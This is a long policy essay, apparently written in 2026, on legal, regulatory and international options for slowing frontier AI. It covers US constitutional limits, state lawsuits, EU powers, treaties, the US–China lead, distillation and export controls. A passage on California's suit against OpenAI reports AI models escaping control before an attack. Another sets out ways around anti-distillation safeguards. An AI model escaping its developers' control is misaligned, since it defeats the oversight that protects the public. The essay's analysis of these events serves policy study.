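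The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that a limit on computing power is such a taking if it leaves chips worth billions of dollars idle. Courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer that could still rent its chips to customers would have a weaker claim than those landowners.

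Companies would have stronger claims if the government destroyed data centres or published trade secrets, which the Court has recognised as property. If the government lost such a case, it would normally have to pay compensation but could keep the rule.

The Fourth Amendment could limit inspections, because inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a business. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A government could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list, but it is a poor candidate because the industry is young and lightly regulated.

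Regulators rarely need to win that argument, because a judge can issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime, as long as the inspection follows a reasonable plan. The judge can do this without warning the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. For records, a law could let the company object before a neutral official while it kept the disputed files intact. Congress could also make access a condition of a licence. Random samples drawn by a published method would fit these requirements well, but round-the-clock access to every employee's messages would be harder to justify.

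### State laws and the California lawsuits

California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither caps development. A state could try to go further by banning the sale within its borders of models that exceed a limit. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. But a company could move its training elsewhere and just not sell the finished model in the state with the ban. A state that tried to control training in another state would face a serious constitutional challenge.

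Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, the administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal rule, or persuade Congress to pass a statute that overrides it.

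The reach of such a statute would depend heavily on its wording. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines AI to include techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". If Congress used that definition and overrode every state law on AI, it would remove state rules on much ordinary software as well as on frontier models. Amodei now wants states to remain largely free to adopt stronger protections than the federal minimum.

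A state can also act through laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during training, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs of their escape in the weeks before the attack. Bonta compares this to building or testing a dangerous car. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

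The attack lasted about two and a half days and is well documented, so the state starts with strong facts. It must still persuade the court that an attack on computers harmed or threatened the public in the way nuisance law requires. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better safeguards. Either side could use these statements.

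If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its agents, monitor them continuously, or stop certain tests until those safeguards were in place. Such an order could work much like a safety checkpoint applied to one company. A general cap on training compute would be much harder to get, because the judge would have to connect the size of OpenAI's models to the harm the state had proved.

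Nonprofits also sued five AI developers in California in November. Private plaintiffs face obstacles that the attorney general does not. Under the state's unfair competition law, for instance, they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it diverted staff time to deal with the problem. Even so, lawsuits take years, and an appeal could delay any order until the models in dispute were obsolete.

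### What the EU can restrict

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over frontier models than any American regulator has. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, arrange its own evaluation of a model, and require access through an interface or to the source code. It can ask the developer to reduce any serious risk it finds. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

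These powers depend on a company bringing its model to the European market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. A developer in California could train a model, keep it out of Europe and use it internally to build a successor. The Commission would have little basis for stopping this, although it could examine the successor when the company wanted to sell it to Europeans.

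Exceeding the EU AI Act's compute threshold is not a violation, even for a model on sale in Europe. The Commission would have to justify any restriction by the risks of that particular model, and the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The EU would need new legislation to impose a cap, a waiting period or a limit on research compute, and it would still have little direct authority over training outside its borders.

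The threat of losing European customers could still make developers more careful during training, since few would want to spend billions on a model they could not sell in Europe. That incentive is much weaker for a model that developers would mainly use to build the next one.

### Treaties and the power to leave them

If the United States and China agreed on limits, American law would offer three ways to approve the deal. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. A president can also make some agreements alone, but these cannot override a statute and are easy for a successor to abandon. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, although the Communist Party's leaders would settle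 the matter beforehand.

Ratifying a treaty might not by itself bind AI companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties create obligations between governments but can't be enforced in American courts until Congress passes further legislation. A treaty that capped training runs would therefore need a federal law providing for inspectors and penalties. If the United States ratified the treaty but the House blocked that law, the country could be bound internationally and still be unable to enforce the cap on its own laboratories.

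The United States can usually leave an international agreement more easily than it can join one. The Constitution does not say who may withdraw from a treaty, and presidents have done so without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty under American law, so Trump needed no vote to abandon it. Congress could require its own consent for withdrawal from an AI treaty, but a president might dispute that condition, and courts have avoided deciding such disputes.

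Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its highest interests, often after three or six months' notice. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to compare the notice period with the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to reach dangerous capabilities after resuming research. If the breakout time were four months, three months' notice would give the other parties little time to respond. The treaty could require a year's notice and continued inspections throughout it, though a government determined to leave might expel the inspectors anyway.

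Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He later agreed to an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline does not require a treaty or limit AI development. The Sanders–Casar bill would make an international ban on superintelligence a goal of US policy, but Congress cannot force another country to sign one.

### Capture by companies and abuse by officials

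Large companies can absorb the cost of rules more easily than small ones, and they have the lawyers and technical staff to influence how a regulator writes those rules. Ferguson is worried about this when he talks of moats. Aidan Gomez of Cohere likewise objects to companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project instead fear that reviewing models case by case would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do.

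Officials can misuse the rules too. An agency that decides which companies may train models could delay one that criticised the president and approve one that donated to his campaign. American AI companies already have reason to worry about this, because in early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Amodei's June proposal would confine the power to block models to four listed risks and require protection against political favouritism. That would help, but "loss of control" is broad enough that officials could still use it to hide a bad motive.

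The types of limit differ in how much room they leave for each kind of misuse.

| Type of limit | What officials must judge | How a large company could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a training run | Where to set the number and what to count | By lobbying for a ceiling just above its own next model |
| Cap on the share of compute for research | Which jobs are capabilities research | By owning more chips, or having its work classed as safety |
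| Waiting period | Which models are significantly better, and whether to extend the wait | By seeking a longer wait for a rival |
| Limit on assessed risk | Almost everything, including the chance of disaster | By shaping the tests and pressing the assessors |

A single numerical ceiling on computing power is the hardest kind of limit for officials to abuse. They have to choose the number, but after that they apply the same test to everyone, and a court can check the arithmetic. The ceiling also restricts the companies with the largest training runs first, so it is a poor way to protect them from newcomers.

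A percentage cap is almost as resistant to political favouritism, apart from disputes over classification, but it favours large companies unless Congress exempts small ones. A fixed waiting period leaves little discretion unless an agency can extend it. If lawmakers give an agency that power, they could require it to publish its reasons, extend the wait for every model that meets the same criteria, and defend the decision before a judge within weeks.

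Congress could also make the whole law expire after two or three years unless renewed. This would limit the damage if a rule were captured or abused. But it would also give companies a reason to stockpile chips and methods while they waited for the law to expire.

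## Developers and countries that are not bound

A limit holds back only the developers who accept it or whose government can enforce it. This is probably the most common objection to slowing down, and people who take the dangers seriously raise it too.

If one careful company paused for a month, its rivals would use the time to release better models, and 80,000 Hours expects customers, investors and the best researchers to move to those rivals. The same pause would put the company further behind as AI takes over research. If a rival's automated researchers made four months of progress at today's pace every month, a one-month pause would leave the careful company four months behind. The least cautious developers would then lead, and the pause would have made the most capable models less safe.

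The same reasoning applies to countries. In *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei accepts part of this argument. His September essay, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The time a domestic limit can provide therefore depends on the size of that lead and on whether China would keep its present pace if American companies slowed.

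### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In data from 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

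Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. In its December analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the lead.

Estimates from 2026 mostly fall within Epoch's range. DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A joint American and British government assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities,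 Chris McGuire writes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. By November the gap may have started to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could grow to nine months as chips become harder to rent and American models harder to copy.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time a follower would need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

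### What chips alone would predict

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories would lead the Chinese ones by about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't copy. By its count, as ChinaTalk reports, the American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. It bases the estimated lead on how capability has grown with compute in the past. As a rough check, at the 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, a 16-fold advantage is worth ln 16 / ln 13.5 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months.

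The institute then estimated that distillation closes 6.5 months of this lead, or about half. It relied on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with its R1 model. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch measured.

The agreement is encouraging, but other combinations would fit nearly as well. The Institute for Progress's policy recommendations put the compute advantage at about ten times. By the same rough check, that is worth a lead of just under 11 months, so copying would offset only about four. Yet the same document cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. The companies behind such an estimate would benefit from government action against copying, which is a reason for some caution. The safest estimate seems to be that copying offsets between a third and a half of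 the lead that chips would otherwise give.

According to ChinaTalk, followers gain more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of their advantages. They can also adopt methods that others have proved, learn from leaks, and buy specialised training data for far less once it is a few months old. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives this delay in getting training materials as one reason a lab can be "months behind" without being worse at research.

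### Why a slower leader slows its followers

Distillation lets a developer that is behind skip much of the computing that reinforcement learning requires, because its model can train on the answers of one that has already found good solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5 percent in early 2024. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

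The reported scale of copying has grown quickly. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months. These are Anthropic's own counts, and China denies the accusation. Toner says the conduct breached the companies' terms of service. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to the American description of it as theft and a security threat.

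A follower that relies on copying can get close to the leader, but has nothing left to copy once it draws level. To overtake, it has to depend on its own chips and ideas. So if American progress stopped, Chinese developers would eventually have to make up the 13 months that their shortage of chips implies, instead of the seven months visible now. If American progress continued at a fraction v of its old pace while China's own work went on as before, they would draw level after

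lead / (1 − v) months.

| American pace | If China only had to close the 7-month gap | If it had to make up 13 months by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half the old pace | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three quarters of the old pace | 28 months | 52 months |

The top right figure is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year. The calculation is crude. Existing American models would still be on sale during a halt, so Chinese developers could keep copying them and get close well before they caught up. Chinese research could also speed up if AI automated more of it. But the calculation suggests that copying mainly determines how closely China follows, while its chips determine when it could overtake.

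Some Chinese executives seem to agree. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with American models and was unlikely to let the company surpass them, according to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that The Information gave a different motive for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

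### Where the link is weak

ByteDance's decision also shows how a follower's progress could stop depending on the leader's. Zhang admitted that the decision was causing the company to fall behind, but ByteDance has other income and can afford to sell weaker models while it builds its own capacity. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that China's large technology companies depend on copying much less than its start-ups do. Slower progress at the American frontier would therefore slow the large companies less than the start-ups.

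Chinese researchers have made important discoveries too, especially in efficiency. ChinaTalk doubts that this changes the overall picture, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and American laboratories also learn of Chinese discoveries. In January Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Both spoke before American companies began to discuss slowing down.

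Theft is a more serious problem. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and needs neither the 13 months nor the chips to train it. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from doing this. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead could even grow if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, but a limit on compute does not require them to do so.

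American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting answers for this purpose. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic's measures might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, and the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

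ChinaTalk describes several ways around developers' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, the customer must be able to see its commands and code, and a distiller can check the code by running it. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges reported in February, targeted this kind of work. Writing software is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

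If the defences hold, China should fall further behind, towards the 13-month lag expected from chips alone. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less. Chinese developers would also have more reason to build the research infrastructure that copying has let them avoid.

### Limits on inputs compared with delayed release

A limit on compute or on AI-assisted research reduces the real American lead. If a cap cut research from 64 to 15 percent of American companies' compute, and Chinese developers kept dividing their chips as they do now, a 16-fold American advantage in research compute would fall to less than fourfold, which is worth about six months by the rough conversion above. Copying would narrow the gap further. American companies would probably stay slightly ahead if their methods improved as fast as before. But the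 cap would also cut the experiments that produce better methods, so the lead could disappear.

ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would erase much of the American lead over China, but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would be a safeguard only if American intelligence agencies noticed in time, which would be hard if the best Chinese models were also secret.

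Delayed release works differently because the companies keep building at full speed. If they hold each new model for six more months before selling it, Chinese developers have to learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese models to stay about the same or widen. But at first the American lead would appear to shrink, because new Chinese models would be competing with older American ones. Politicians who watch public rankings might conclude that the policy was failing.

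The option that best protects the lead does the least to reduce dangers inside the laboratory. A company could combine the two options, and a waiting period gives it a particular reason to do so. If a developer sells a new model immediately but may not use it for its own research for 90 days, a Chinese rival can spend those 90 days copying the model or using it for research through a reseller. Delaying the public release by the same 90 days would prevent this, but the public would lose its early experience of new models, which the AI Futures Project counts among the benefits of an age rule.

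### Export controls

If chips determine when China could overtake the United States, restrictions on chips do the most to let the United States slow down without being overtaken. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its suppliers can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. The American advantage in chips available to developers is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies also get American chips.

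Chinese companies get American chips in several ways, some of them legal. In January the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, although the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chip makers. Rodriguez reports that Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers relabelled other chips under an invented brand. The largest channel is renting, and most of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted American chips in Thailand.

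Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting, that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. But the controls also encourage the independence they are meant to prevent. DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei's chips.

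The Institute for Progress wants Congress to close the remaining gaps. The MATCH Act would extend controls to the older lithography machines that China still buys, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to verify their location. The institute thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage above a hundredfold and, together with action against distillation, extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold would add nearly 11 months to the lead, by the rough conversion used here. The full effect would take time, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have.

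Another reason a cap on American research would need such controls is that it would free computing power. Without rules on who may rent that power, some of it could go to the Chinese developers that the cap does not bind. More customer traffic would also make distillation harder to detect.

Qian doubts that a larger lead would ever bring about a slowdown. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. In her view, the fear of China rests on advantages in talent, electricity and data that China is said to have but that matter little at the frontier, so no measured lead will end it. Her doubts are reasonable, since export controls make time for safety work only if the government decides in advance what lead is enough and is willing to give up some of it.

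### Rivals at home

Congress could bind every American developer at once, which would remove most of the disadvantage that careful developers face against domestic competitors. Until it does, the companies' commitments are uneven. Anthropic has its 14-day wait, while OpenAI has called for limits without giving numbers.

Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested he would support managing the pace of development, according to the Institute for Progress. In May, when he still ran the company, he said that all leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improving AI. Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the heads of Google and Meta both signed the White House Accord, but neither document commits a company to a waiting period or a cap.

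A law that covered only frontier companies would also miss the developers just behind them. If Microsoft has overtaken OpenAI in pretraining, as it claims, a list of covered companies could quickly go out of date.

Money and staff seem less likely to move to China. Qian reports that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and offer fewer chips for experiments, though a strict American cap would reduce the difference in chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

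### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them without supervision. No government can recall downloaded copies or apply a waiting period to everyone who has one. Epoch AI notes that the gap between China and the United States closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models.

These models are also a commercial threat. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which advises Congress on China, says permissive licences and low prices have sped the spread of Chinese AI. If a limit stopped American models from improving, a free model only half a year behind would soon be good enough for many of their customers.

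A dangerous ability in a closed American model will probably appear in a freely available one some months later. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have wide access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It also thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, well above Epoch's estimates. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, which many more developers could afford. A slowdown in the United States can delay this spread and give defenders time to prepare, but can't prevent it.

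### Talks with China

The long-term solution is to bring unbound countries into a binding agreement, and checking compliance would require the methods already described for rival states. AP reports that Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a general slowdown or pause would be the most difficult.

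The two governments have not yet reached even the easiest of these. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios and Reuters reported. China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Institute for Progress suggests using the talks to write common guidelines on automated AI research and discuss which verification technology each side would accept. American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which is a modest precedent.

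Chinese officials speak of serious risks from AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article that AI could threaten China's political and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT as tools that could help people find and exploit software flaws, according to AP's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026). These worries give Beijing reason to control what people do with AI and who can use foreign models, but it could do both without slowing its own developers. Chen's warning is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on capability.

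Better evidence may come when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that this would happen before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Mythos led the White House to introduce something close to compulsory approval for frontier models, and asks whether Beijing would license such a model, restrict access to it, or let its developer release it freely.
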